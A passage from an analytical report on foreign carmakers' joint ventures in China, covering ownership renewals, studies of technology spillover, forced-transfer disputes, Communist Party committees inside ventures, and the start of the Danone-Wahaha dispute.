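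It is hard to know how much politics mattered. Only days before Tavares spoke, Stellantis had told AFP that its withdrawal was "not linked" to a decision by the Chinese government (Malay Mail, 2022). The venture was also losing money and later went bankrupt, and Stellantis had less than 1% of the Chinese market. GAC may have refused for political reasons or because it saw little point in a new arrangement for a failing business.

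BMW and Stellantis both wanted to raise their stakes from 50% to 75%, and both needed their partner's consent. BMW had a signed contract with a price and a partner that badly needed the venture to continue, while Stellantis had only a memorandum whose force its partner disputed. Lifting the cap allowed foreign owners to buy more shares but did not oblige anyone to sell them. Each purchase also still needed government approval, as Just Auto noted when BMW completed its deal.

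### Why the others kept equal shares

After Stellantis left, Andrew Hart, chief executive of the consultancy SBD Automotive, told fDi Intelligence that ventures between Western and Chinese carmakers would probably keep splitting up gradually. Some did, but in the summer of 2026 two of the largest renewed on the old terms. Honda and GAC agreed on 20 July to keep their 50-50 ownership and continue to 2038. On 5 August General Motors and SAIC added twenty years to a contract due to expire in 2027. General Motors also owns only 44% of a second venture with SAIC, SAIC-GM-Wuling, according to WardsAuto.

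These companies may have been satisfied with their partners, or they may have depended on them for production licences, dealers and political protection. A buyout may have cost too much, or the Chinese market may no longer have been worth the extra money. The Stellantis case suggests that some may also have wanted a majority stake but could not get one.

The renewals do show that these companies did not want to leave. Honda's sales in China had fallen by 60% in five years, according to Carscoops' *Honda's China Sales Fell 60% In Five Years* (2026), but it still renewed for another ten years. General Motors could have let its contract lapse, especially after 2024, when it and SAIC cut jobs in what CBT News describes as a $5 billion restructuring. But renewing a contract is much cheaper than buying another quarter of the company. Both carmakers may have thought China worth staying in but not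 worth a further large investment. General Motors is also narrowing its business there, and Chevrolet sales in China are expected to end, according to Caixin's *GM, SAIC Renew China Venture Through 2047 as Chevrolet Faces Exit* (2026).

Carmakers' satisfaction with their partners is harder to measure. Chief executives would praise their partners at signing ceremonies whatever they thought of them, because they still have to work together. Tavares, for example, spoke bluntly only after Stellantis had decided to leave.

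What the carmakers did is probably a better guide. After decades of experience with Chinese partners, Toyota took full ownership of its new business and Volkswagen took three-quarters of its own. If they had valued equal partnership for its own sake, we would expect to see it in these businesses too. General Motors is an exception, having launched its new range of electric Buicks inside its equal venture, SAIC-GM. That seems to have gone well, and the venture's sales of new energy vehicles rose by 81% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 50,000.

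General Motors has a good reason to keep its partnership with SAIC, because much of its Chinese engineering takes place at PATAC, a development centre founded with the joint venture in 1997. PATAC now has more than 3,000 research and development staff and more than 6,000 patents. It used to adapt General Motors' global models for Chinese buyers, but it now develops whole cars, including the platform under the new Buicks, and works with the Chinese company Momenta on automated driving. Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM* (2026) lists the centre among the reasons for the renewal, along with seven profitable quarters in a row and access to Chinese suppliers. A wholly owned factory could also buy Chinese batteries, but it would not come with thousands of engineers who already know the company's cars. The renewal increases General Motors' dependence on local engineers, since Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIC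 Motor, GM extend partnership through 2047* (2026) says that local teams will lead the development of new models.

There is less evidence that carmakers still need a partner for political cover. Tesla and Toyota both built in Shanghai without one. An established company might still worry that a rejected partner and that partner's government owner could harm its factories and dealers. Audi's dispute with its dealers in 2016 and 2017 showed how expensive such a dispute could be.

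The cost of a buyout is almost impossible to judge, because BMW's is the only price available, but it may depend on how much the Chinese partner relies on the venture. BMW, Honda and General Motors all had contracts due to end in 2027 or 2028, after the cap had gone, so each could in principle have threatened to carry on alone. Only BMW gained a majority. Its partner, Brilliance, relied on BMW for all of its profit. General Motors' partner, SAIC, had its own brands and a second large foreign partner, so it could more easily have refused to sell or asked a high price. However, General Motors may never have asked for a majority, which would also explain why it didn't get one.

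So the record counts against the explanations that these companies generally wanted to leave China, or that they generally kept equal shares because they liked sharing control. It doesn't show whether they kept those shares because they depended on the partner, because a buyout was too expensive, or because the partner refused to sell. All three explanations predict that companies will take control of new businesses and leave the ownership of old ones unchanged. To tell them apart, we would need to know who offered to buy, at what price, and how the partner answered, but even Stellantis's bid became public only because it went wrong.

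## How much technology passed to the Chinese partners

The technology that foreign firms put into their joint ventures is fairly easy to trace, because it came as product lines, machinery and licences. Spillover, the know-how that reached other firms, is much harder to measure. A Chinese partner's own cars may have improved because of its joint venture, or because all Chinese carmakers were improving.

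### What carmakers learned from their ventures

In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two explanations. They use surveys of new-car buyers that the research firm J.D. Power ran in China from 2001 to 2014, covering models that made up over 90% of sales. Owners reported defects, such as an engine that would not start or a broken cup holder, and rated about 100 features. Bai and colleagues built nineteen measures of quality from the answers, including ones for engines, seats and fuel economy.

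They could not compare the partners' cars from before and after the ventures began, because the partners had no passenger cars of their own until later. Instead, they looked at what each company's cars were relatively good at. BMW's venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW makes cars that use little fuel. If partners learn from their ventures, Brilliance's own cars should be relatively good on engines and FAW's on fuel economy. They first subtracted each model's overall quality, leaving only its relative strengths and weaknesses, and then tested whether the partner's cars resembled the venture's cars more than other Chinese cars did.

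A modest amount of technology passed to the Chinese partners in carmaking joint ventures. When a venture's car model scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure, its Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher than other Chinese firms' models. This link is about 17% as strong as the one between two models from the same venture. Bai and colleagues calculate that having a joint venture accounted for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014.

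The 8.3% figure requires an extra assumption, because it describes overall quality and the test measures relative strengths. Bai and colleagues assume that 0.098 applies to the whole gap between the partners' starting point, 498 defects per 100 cars, and the ventures' average of 179. This gives about 31 fewer defects, out of a total fall of 375. The true figure could be quite different if partners learned general quality control more or less easily than engine design.

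The 8.3% also excludes whatever the whole industry learned from the ventures, because it measures only the extra benefit of being the partner. It is therefore not an estimate of how much technology China gained from foreign carmakers in total. A Harvard summary by Duarte presents the result as a counterpoint to claims of coerced technology loss, but the result is weak evidence against those claims, since a company could lose a great deal of technology to firms other than its partner.

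Very little of the know-how moved through patents. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving Chinese car firms between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. Workers and suppliers seem to have mattered more. Among people on LinkedIn who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27% went to that venture's own partner, against the 9% expected if they had moved at random. Bai and colleagues attribute 34% of the spillover to such moves and 14% to shared suppliers, though they warn that their data are incomplete and do not establish cause. The resemblance was strongest in ventures more than ten years old. It grew with the number of cars the venture had built, while the partner's own output made no difference.

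These figures can't distinguish legitimate learning from copying. If FAW did copy Volkswagen's engine, as a German newspaper alleged, the survey data would look much the same as if FAW had hired the engineers who knew how to build it.

### Why the partners' own cars still lagged

*Joint ventures and technology adoption* (Howell, 2018) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. When China introduced fuel-economy standards, carmakers had to adopt better technology or sacrifice quality, for example by fitting a weaker engine. Firms with joint ventures reduced the quality and price of their cars relative to firms without joint ventures.

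Howell's explanation is that a partner's own cars compete with its venture's cars. If SAIC improves its own brand and a customer buys one of its cars instead of a Volkswagen from the Shanghai venture, SAIC gains the profit on its own car but loses its half of the profit on the Volkswagen. A carmaker with no foreign partner, such as Geely, has no venture profit to lose, so it has more reason to invest in better cars. However, all the Chinese partners were state-owned, while many of their rivals were private, so state ownership might explain some of the difference.

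Both studies can be right because they measure different things. A joint venture can make its Chinese partner better at building cars but also less interested in building them. For example, Brilliance might learn enough from BMW to score 6 for engines and 4 for interiors, then rely on its income from the venture, invest too little, and let both scores fall by one point. Bai and colleagues would find the same resemblance to BMW before and after the fall, because they subtract overall quality. Howell's comparison could detect the fall but not the resemblance.

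Much of the industry's history fits this. In 2004 only 2% of the cars that SAIC and its ventures made were Chinese designs, according to Hinrich Foundation (2025), and in 2019 analysts still said that the big state-owned groups had no competitive brands of their own. Brilliance, which depended on BMW for all its profit, is an extreme case. An early Wilson Center study found some evidence that foreign investment had weakened Chinese carmakers' incentive to innovate, but it attributed part of the problem to inconsistent government policy.

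The defect figures give less support to Howell's argument. Between 2001 and 2003 the partners' own cars had 485 defects per 100 vehicles, against 348 for other Chinese carmakers. By 2014 the partners had slightly fewer defects than the others, 123 against 133. But a reliable car can still have an outdated engine, and the fuel standards tested the choice of technology.

### Other industries and the whole economy

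*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) studies Chinese manufacturing as a whole from 1998 to 2007. It matches an official list of joint ventures with company accounts and patent applications, covering about 17,900 Chinese partner firms and 115,700 others. Foreign investors tended to choose partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative. The paper therefore compares how each partner's performance changed after its venture began with how other firms' performance changed over the same years.

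The partners became more productive and more innovative. Other Chinese firms in the same industry also gained, as did the ventures' suppliers. The partners' gains were typically largest when the foreign investor was American, German or British. In an earlier version of the study, Jiang and co-authors estimated that joint ventures produced perhaps twice as much spillover as wholly foreign-owned companies.

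By one measure, foreign investors favoured firms whose productivity was already rising, so some of the later gains might have come without a joint venture. State ownership also made a firm less likely to be chosen, and the government held on average only 10% of the partners' equity. The results therefore mostly describe partners with little or no state ownership, and may not apply to companies like SAIC and FAW.

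Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, use a mathematical model of the world economy to estimate the effects of the technology-for-market bargain on whole countries. They find large gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) estimates that by 2010, more than half of all the technology that Chinese firms owned had come from foreign firms. It also estimates that the advanced countries' stock of knowledge was about 5% smaller than it would have been without the policy, because companies invest less in inventions that they will have to share.

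The economists inferred these transfers from foreign investment rather than observing them directly. They estimated how much technology China must have demanded for their model to produce the investment that actually took place. If other things drove that investment, such as cheap land or tax breaks, the economists could have mistaken their effects for those of technology demands.

"More than half" and 8.3% are shares of different things, so both can be true. "More than half" is a share of all the technology that Chinese firms owned, from any foreign source and in any industry. The 8.3% is a share of one improvement in one group of carmakers, and it includes only what those firms gained beyond their Chinese rivals.

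The bargain was more tolerable for foreign firms because it usually applied only in China. When a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly owned a Chinese patent, there was almost always either no matching foreign patent or one held by the foreign partner alone. SAIC could share the rights to make General Motors' cars in China, but it couldn't use those rights to sell the same cars in the United States. Prescott expected some technology to leak anyway, especially to countries with weaker patent protection.

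### Why a foreign firm releases know-how in stages

A company that has agreed to share its know-how still has a reason to do it slowly. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) shows why with a model of three parties, which in the Chinese case are a foreign firm, a Chinese partner and a government that wants the partner to learn. In each period the government pays the foreign firm, for example with tax breaks, cheap land or guaranteed orders, and the firm then chooses how much to teach the partner. Teaching costs the firm nothing at the time, but it makes the partner a stronger competitor for good, because the partner can't unlearn what it knows.

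The model assumes that no court can measure how much the firm has taught, so the two sides cannot write an enforceable contract. Contracts for high-speed trains and nuclear reactors were different, since they could list much of the technology that China was buying. Without such a contract, the government would have no reason to keep paying once the firm had taught everything, and the firm would have no reason to teach if it were paid in full in advance. The only workable arrangement is for the firm to teach a little at a time and be paid after each step.

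How much it teaches depends on the discount factor, written δ. This is the value today of receiving one unit of income in the next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the parties are patient or confident that their relationship will last. Let π be the government's income per period and w the foreign firm's, both of which depend on how much the partner knows. In the best contract for the government, from the second period onwards,

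δ × (π next period − π now) = w last period − w now

The right-hand side is the income the firm loses in every period because of its latest teaching. The left-hand side is what the government gains in every later period from the next round, discounted because it starts one period later. The government has to compensate the firm for its loss and will do so only if the next round is worth at least as much. Transfer continues as long as this holds.

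Kuang and colleagues give an example in which s is the share of the firm's know-how that the partner has, π = s, w = 0.6 − 0.5s², and δ = 0.8. The partner's knowledge rises towards 0.8, the level that maximises δπ + w, in steps given by the formula.

| Period | Partner's knowledge | Firm's income before payment | Government's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.400 |
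| 2 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.149 |
| Long run | approaches 0.800 | approaches 0.280 | approaches 0 |

In period 0 the firm teaches the partner 40% of what it knows, with no payment in advance. This cuts the firm's income by 0.08 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.8, that permanent loss is worth 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.40, so the government pays 0.40 in period 1. In return, the firm raises the partner's knowledge from 0.4 to 0.5. This is worth 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.40 to the government, so it breaks even. The steps keep shrinking, and the partner has about 69% of the know-how after ten rounds and never gets beyond 80%.

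In this example the ceiling equals the discount factor, δ. If δ fell to 0.5, the firm would teach 25% in the first round and never more than half in total. More generally, Kuang and colleagues prove that the firm transfers nothing if δ is too low, and eventually transfers everything, though never all at once, if δ is high enough.

Kuang and colleagues apply the model to SAIC's two big ventures. The foreign carmakers contributed know-how and product lines as their share of the capital, which fits the model's large first step. Government support then continued for decades. Shanghai guaranteed purchases of Volkswagen's Santana as taxis, and from 1991 to 2007 eligible foreign companies paid no income tax for their first two profitable years and half the normal rate for the next three. As late as 2022, SAIC Volkswagen got a plot of land from the city at what the researchers call an ultra-low price.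 SAIC learned slowly and did not launch its own car brand, Roewe, until 2006, 22 years after signing with Volkswagen.

Kuang and colleagues also contrast Volkswagen's close work with SAIC on electric and self-driving cars with a 2012 report that General Motors was keeping its most valuable clean-car technology from SAIC. They suggest that Volkswagen had a higher discount factor, meaning it gave more weight to future gains, because relations between China and the EU were steadier than those between China and the United States.

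This comparison is weak. The evidence on Volkswagen comes from its 2024 announcement, made twelve years after the report on General Motors. By then Volkswagen needed Chinese technology, so it may have been open more to learn than to teach. The model can't represent this, because it assumes that the foreign firm always knows more. Volkswagen had also kept its gearboxes and other core components in companies that it controlled. General Motors has since renewed with SAIC to a later date than Volkswagen has, which does not suggest that it has little faith in the future.

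Volkswagen's habit of renewing early fits the model better. If both sides knew when the relationship would end, the government would have no reason to reward the firm for the last round of teaching, so the firm would not provide it. The round before would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier round. Renewing years ahead avoids this because neither side knows when the relationship will end. The scheme also needs know-how that the owner can hand over in pieces, as with engines and gearboxes, whereas anyone who receives a copy of an AI model's weights gets the whole model at once.

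### Whether China forced the transfers

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The investigation found that China used ownership caps, joint venture requirements and its approval procedures to pressure American companies into transferring technology. According to Bai and colleagues, concern about this policy was a key stated reason for US tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods that year.

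The United States and the European Union also each filed a complaint against China at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2018. The complaints focused on written rules, which are much easier to prove than unwritten pressure. One of these rules let a joint venture keep using licensed technology after the licence had expired. Neither complaint led to a ruling, and the rule on expired licences was no longer in force by the time the Foreign Investment Law took effect.

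China replied that foreign companies had signed their contracts voluntarily. In a sense this was true, since they could have stayed out of China. But the ownership cap prevented carmakers from building cars there alone, and the government could change the terms later. The industry consultant Michael Dunne describes one such change in a 2021 interview with The Wire China, *Michael Dunne on China JVs and Electric Vehicle Startups*. Until about 2009, foreign carmakers owned their technology and licensed it to their ventures. The government then told them that to stay in the Chinese market, they would have to set up new electric-car ventures in which both partners would immediately own all the technology equally.

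Pressure to transfer technology is hard to document. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to stop making technology transfer a condition of market access, but Prescott argues that the promise was hard to enforce. The negotiations were secret, companies had no incentive to complain in public, and they had to keep quiet to enter the market. Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems. In a 2018 report by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, cited by Bai and colleagues, 21% of 434 companies reported pressure to transfer technology. The share was higher in the industries that mattered most to the state, including aerospace (44%) and chemicals (41%).

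Wolfgang Keller, one of the economists behind the study of all manufacturing, thought American claims of technology "piracy" were exaggerated. In Coalition for Prosperous America's *Study Shows Big Benefits to Chinese Companies From Joint Ventures*, he says one could argue that access to the larger Chinese market balanced out China's more aggressive efforts to learn. The manufacturing study also gives some reason to doubt that compulsion drove the technology transfer. China dropped the joint venture requirement for many activities when it joined the WTO, and spillovers from joint ventures to other Chinese firms in the same industry then grew. Jiang and colleagues think foreign firms became more willing to share once they trusted China's rules more, although so much else changed in those years that it's hard to be sure.

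Even a fully voluntary contract can harm people who did not sign it, so China's reply doesn't settle whether the American government had a legitimate complaint. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that joint ventures in China benefited large American firms but hurt smaller ones and lowered American workers' real wages. In their model, banning the ventures from 1999 would have raised US welfare by 1.2%. A large company may do well from selling in China even after it has strengthened a Chinese competitor, but its smaller American rivals face the same competitor without the Chinese sales.

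Since 2020 the Foreign Investment Law has banned officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer and required them to keep foreign companies' trade secrets confidential. Luo (2021), in *The Intellectual Property Protection System of the Foreign Investment Law*, calls this a milestone and attributes it partly to long-standing American pressure. Analysing the law as a game between China and foreign investors, Luo concludes that China should enforce it strictly and that investors should be "moderately cautious".

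Caution seems sensible, because the ban applies to government agencies and their staff. A state-owned company that asks for technology as a condition of a joint venture is negotiating as a business, and the law encourages technical cooperation on terms the parties agree. A foreign firm that suspects an official is behind the request would have to show this, probably while it needs that official's approval for something else.

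## Communist Party committees inside joint ventures

The Chinese state can also influence a joint venture through the Communist Party, whose members form Party organisations inside many of the companies where they work. The Party's constitution calls for one in any enterprise with at least three Party members. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* makes this a legal duty and requires the company to provide "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities. A small organisation is usually called a cell or branch, while a large company has a Party committee.

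The Party organisation's legal role depends on who owns the company. In a state-invested company, Article 170 gives it a "leading role", which includes studying and discussing major business matters, usually before the board does. Zeng (2026) argues in *From Party Policy to Law*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, that Party organisations have replaced boards as the real top decision-makers in state companies. In other companies, including most foreign-invested ones, the law gives the Party organisation a right to exist but no role in running the business.

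Joint ventures do not fit clearly into either group. The law defines a state-invested company as one the state has invested in and either wholly owns or controls. A 50-50 venture like SAIC Volkswagen seems to fall outside this definition. FAW-Volkswagen is harder to classify because its majority owner is a state company, not the government itself.

The Party once had less power in state companies. According to Zeng, Party organisations ran state factories under Mao, but in 1986 Deng Xiaoping's reforms put the factory chief in charge and barred the Party secretary from also holding that job. The Party changed course after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. In 1997 it told the boards of state companies to seek the Party organisation's advice on major issues, although the Company Law gave Party organisations no such role until a revision took effect in 2024. Volkswagen signed its contract with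 SAIC in 1984, when the Party was starting to withdraw from factory management, so the venture's early years may be a poor guide to one founded today.

### Overlapping posts

The 1997 policy also encouraged Party officials to hold company posts. The chair of a state company's board is now commonly its Party secretary too. In private companies, 64% of Party committee secretaries were also senior managers, according to a 2021 Party report cited in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025).

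A joint venture's Party secretary might also be its Chinese deputy general manager, who would report to the general manager on company business and to a higher Party committee, probably the state partner's, on Party business. Suppose a foreign general manager wants to close a factory. The deputy hears about it at a management meeting and raises it in the venture's Party committee, which informs the partner's committee. By the time the plan reaches the board, the Chinese directors may already have instructions on how to vote, and the foreign directors will see the votes but not the instructions.

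Some of this would happen without the Party. Directors usually follow the wishes of the owner that appointed them, and Volkswagen's directors in Shanghai presumably consult their head office too. But a Party committee answers to higher Party bodies, whose aims may differ from the state partner's commercial aims.

A Party committee is also harder to hold responsible. Zeng points out that members with no company post, such as full-time deputy secretaries, owe none of the legal duties that directors owe. A controlling shareholder who instructs a director to harm the company is liable for the damage, but a Party committee is not a shareholder. In a joint AI project, a Western owner whose partner blocked a safety measure might be unable to find out who made the decision.

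### State companies change their charters

In August 2015 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council told state companies to give their Party organisations a formal legal position. The government was inviting more private investment into these companies and wanted to keep control of them. In 2016 Xi Jinping called Party leadership the "root and soul" of state companies. The following year SASAC, the state's ownership agency, circulated ten model clauses for their charters. Some were symbolic, such as a reference to the Party's constitution, but others required the board to consult the Party committee before major decisions, or let the Party nominate directors and managers.

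Shareholders had to approve the changes by a two-thirds vote. Lin and Milhaupt (2021) report in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* that the vote fell short in January 2017 at Tianjin Real Estate Development, a listed state company. SASAC then temporarily suspended such votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The Tianjin company held a second vote in May, and shareholders approved the changes almost unanimously.

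Some state companies also wanted Party clauses in the charters of their joint ventures. For the Reuters article *In China, the Party's push for influence inside foreign firms stirs fears*, Martina (2017) interviewed 13 executives of foreign companies. Eight were worried about the Party's demands or had noticed more Party activity. One said that a state-owned partner wanted to bring Party personnel into the venture's management, have the venture pay the Party organisation's costs, and make one person both chair and Party secretary. An official at Sinopec, the centrally owned oil company, told the Party's newspaper that Sinopec had demanded Party clauses from all its foreign joint venture partners.

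The foreign partners could legally refuse, because the old unanimity rule still applied to changes in a joint venture's charter. The executive whose partner made the three demands said the company had resisted so far. But a company that refused could lose its partner's goodwill. Almén and Carlsson report that wholly foreign-owned companies, which had no state partner to make such demands, did not face the same pressure.

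### The foreign chambers object

In late July 2017, executives from more than a dozen large European companies met in Beijing to discuss the Party's growing role. The European Chamber of Commerce, which organised the meeting, published its position on 3 November in *Chamber stance on the governance of joint ventures* (2017). It accepted that the management of state companies was China's affair and that foreign companies had to allow Party organisations, but it objected to giving those organisations a decision-making role in joint ventures. The Chamber knew of no legal basis for this, since the law then made the board the highest authority in a joint venture. It warned that the change would deter new investment and lead some companies to reconsider their existing ventures.

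The Delegations of German Industry and Commerce, which represent German business in China, raised a broader objection on 24 November. They did not think foreign companies should generally be "required to promote the development of any political party within company structures", according to China Banking News' *German Businesses Threatens to Withdraw from China Over Communist Party Cells*. They also warned that companies might leave China if the Party kept trying to interfere in their business, as The Diplomat's *Why German Companies Are Threatening to Retreat From China* (2017) reports.

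The largest German carmakers stayed. BMW agreed the next year to buy control of its joint venture, and Volkswagen has since renewed its contract with SAIC to 2040. Perhaps the state partners dropped their demands, or the carmakers decided to accept them.

China's State Council information office told Reuters that Party organisations did not interfere in the normal operations of joint ventures. The Fiscal Times reported that Qi Yu, a deputy head of the Party department in charge of appointments, said in October 2017 that foreign companies welcomed Party cells because they explained Chinese policy and helped settle disputes.

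The official count that month was 106,000 foreign-invested companies with Party organisations, up from 47,000 in 2011 (AsiaNews, 2017). There does not seem to be a newer official figure. The practice dates back to the 1990s, according to Wu and Wong of the South China Morning Post. The increase shows that the Party was organising in many more of these companies, but the total does not distinguish cells that arrange cinema trips from committees that vet investments.

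### What the charters show

Lin and Milhaupt checked whether 3,446 listed nonfinancial Chinese companies had added Party clauses to their charters between 2015 and 2018. About 90% of the state-owned companies had done so, although the policy was mandatory for all of them. Nearly 6% of the private companies had also added clauses, although the policy did not apply to them. The table shows how many of the companies that changed their charters adopted each clause.

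| Clause | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Top executives also sit on the committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
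| The chair is also the Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Almost every company that changed its charter accepted a Party committee, but many state companies left out the clauses that would have given it real power. State companies with large outside shareholders were less likely to change their charters, and when they did, they gave the Party less of a role in decisions. State companies with shares listed in Hong Kong or abroad were about as likely as others to change their charters, but they adopted roughly one fewer of the ten clauses.

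This suggests that outside shareholders can limit the Party's formal powers even in a state company, which is fairly good news for a foreign owner with a large stake. However, a charter shows only what a Party committee is allowed to do. A board could consult the committee every month and never change a decision as a result, or a secretary with no formal powers could strongly influence a manager who wants a promotion. In addition, the study covers listed companies, while most joint ventures between foreign firms and state companies have no public shareholders.

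### Whether the Party changed any decisions

The clearest example in a foreign company comes from Martina's interview with a sales and marketing head at a large American consumer goods firm. The executive said the firm's Party cell had pushed for a new facility in a district where the local government was promoting investment, and the firm put it there. But the executive was anonymous, and the firm might have chosen that district anyway.

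Martina also describes a Party unit's failed attempt to gain influence at a European manufacturer with a joint venture in southern China. The company had let the unit meet on its premises after working hours but refused its request for overtime pay. When the unit then demanded that the company hire more Party members and tried to influence investment decisions, the manager told it that this was off limits.

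Most of the Swedish managers whom Almén and Carlsson interviewed regarded Party activities as an internal matter with no effect on their business. The owner of one small company had agreed to set up a Party organisation to stay on good terms with the local Party committee, and called it "a box-ticking exercise". But a representative of a large company knew of two cases in which the Party had tried to influence business decisions.

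Chinese state media give similar accounts. China Daily's *Foreign businesses admire their Party workers as a 'symbol of excellence'* (2017) describes a Nanchang subsidiary of the German medical supplier Fresenius Kabi. The subsidiary's manager at first feared that a Party branch would interfere with the business, but the Party members' performance changed minds. A state newspaper was unlikely to choose an example that ended badly, but a Party member at an American company in Shanghai gave Martina a similar account of tree planting, cheap outings and emailed summaries of government news.

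A Party organisation can also help a company in trouble. An interviewee in the Swedish study described a firm with almost 5,000 employees that was losing money because of serious mismanagement. At the same time, the local government and local Party committees were trying to take a share of its earnings. The firm's own Party organisation helped it open talks with the provincial government, and the interviewee doubted that the firm would otherwise have survived "in one piece".

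These accounts can all be true, since Party organisations differ between companies. The useful organisations may also have the most potential power. A Party secretary who can get the provincial government to help a foreign company can presumably also give that government information the company would prefer to keep private.

Almén and Carlsson review larger studies of Chinese private companies, which link Party organisations to more innovation, more stable jobs and less manipulation of accounts. Another study in their review found that private companies became less profitable after the state bought a stake of more than 5%, partly because of the Party organisations that came with the investment. The Chinese owners and managers of these companies often belong to the Party, so the effects may be weaker in a joint venture where the foreign company appoints half the board.

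The surveys by foreign business chambers measure how political companies find business in China, which reveals little about Party committees. In the European Chamber's 2024 survey, 55% of companies said that business in China had become more political over the past year, compared with 59% in 2023 and 50% in 2022. The companies could have been thinking of trade disputes, new laws or pressure from their home governments.

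### Why there is so little evidence

Foreign managers often know little about the Party organisations in their own companies. Some managers in the Swedish study did not know whether their company had one, and others confused it with the trade union, which is also under Party leadership. Several deliberately did not ask employees whether they were Party members. These managers may be right when they say that the Party has no influence on their business, but they would not necessarily notice if it did.

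Executives who know about the committees have reasons to keep quiet. Complaining in public could offend officials in China, and praising the Party could alarm politicians at home. All 13 executives who spoke to Martina asked for anonymity. Reuters also asked 20 large multinationals, and only Samsung and Nokia confirmed that they had Party units in China.

No public register lists the foreign companies that have Party organisations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises the US Congress, recommended requiring listed American companies with facilities in China to report each year on any Party committees there and the decisions those committees may have taken part in. *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also called for more openness about the Party's influence in particular firms. Such reports would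 at least show how common the committees are, but they would be less useful for finding hidden influence, since a company can only report what its managers know.

### The rules in 2026

A joint venture must still allow a Party organisation, but the Company Law does not clearly give that organisation a say in running a venture that the state does not control. The Party has meanwhile tightened supervision of the people who run state companies. Revised rules on their conduct, issued in February 2026, also apply to leaders of companies "effectively controlled by the state", according to Xinhua's *China tightens integrity rules for leaders of state-owned enterprises* (2026). The rules could therefore cover Chinese managers in some joint ventures.

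Some foreign owners are now more vulnerable to the demands made in 2017, because under the two-thirds rule a state partner with 75% of the votes can normally write a role for the Party into the charter by itself. Volkswagen can still block such a change at both of its main ventures, but it cannot stop SAIC's or FAW's own Party committee from discussing the venture's business before the Chinese directors vote.

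BMW is in the strongest position because its majority is large enough to remove a Party clause without its partner's agreement. It would still have to provide for a Party organisation among the employees, since Article 18 applies to every company in China.

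## Danone and Wahaha: enforcing a joint venture contract

Danone, the French food company, owned 51% of its joint ventures with Wahaha, China's largest drinks company. It chose most of the directors and had a contract that barred its partner from competing. Danone still lost the business in 2009, on the day arbitrators in Stockholm found that its partner had broken the contract.

### The 1996 venture and its trademark

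Danone signed the joint venture agreement in February 1996 with Hangzhou Wahaha Group, led by its founder, Zong Qinghou. According to *Danone v. Wahaha* (Dickinson, 2007), Danone invested through Jinjia, a Singapore holding company it set up with a Hong Kong investor. Jinjia put in 500 million yuan in cash and took 51% of the joint venture. Wahaha Group contributed only its trademark, which an appraiser had valued at 100 million yuan, and promised not to use the mark for anything outside the joint venture.

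If the two foreign investors each held half of Jinjia, each had an indirect share of 25.5%, and Wahaha Group, with 49%, regarded itself as the largest owner. In 1998 Danone bought out the Hong Kong investor and gained control of all 51%. According to Dickinson, Zong felt that Danone had misled Wahaha from the start. But Danone's *Fact sheet the dispute with Mr Zong Qinghou* (2007) says the original agreement gave foreign shareholders a majority. Wahaha's own later account, PR Newswire's *Wahaha Reviews 21-0 Whitewash Against Danone* (2009), describes Danone as already controlling Jinjia before 1998, which makes Zong's complaint less convincing.

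Wahaha Group applied to transfer the Wahaha trademark to the venture in 1996 and again in 1997, but China's Trademark Office refused both times. The group was then state-owned, and the Office considered its well-known mark state property. Bu, in *Danone v. Wahaha*, finds little basis for the refusal in trademark law, though it fitted government policy on state assets. The Office gave its decision only orally, and neither partner challenged it in court within the two years the law allowed.

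In May 1999 the partners instead signed an exclusive licence meant to give the venture the same benefits as owning the mark. They feared the Office would reject the licence too, so they filed a shortened version, and the Office never saw the full one. The arrangement kept a profitable business going, but Danone's rights now depended on a document that a Chinese court could treat as a way around the refusal.

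### Zong's parallel companies

Zong chaired the ventures and had "almost total management control", according to *Danone win in Wahaha tussle* (Dyer, 2007). He filled the management with relatives and people from Wahaha Group. Danone supervised through the board and acknowledged that it had no executive at the Hangzhou headquarters, so Zong had working control despite Danone's formal control.

From about 2000, Zong and Wahaha Group set up companies outside the venture that sold the same drinks under the same name. Dickinson cites Chinese press reports that one sales force sold both sets of products and that Zong divided the profits between the two businesses. Offshore companies linked to Zong's wife and daughter owned much of the parallel business. Danone counted 39 parallel companies in 2007, while Bu gives 61. Danone and Wahaha agreed that the parallel companies had assets of 5.6 billion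 yuan and made a profit of 1.04 billion yuan in 2006.

Danone says it noticed something odd in the venture's figures in 2005. It asked for 51% of the parallel companies instead of suing, and in December 2006 Zong signed an agreement to sell the stake for 4 billion yuan. Zong then withdrew, saying that the other shareholders objected and that Danone had forced him to sign.

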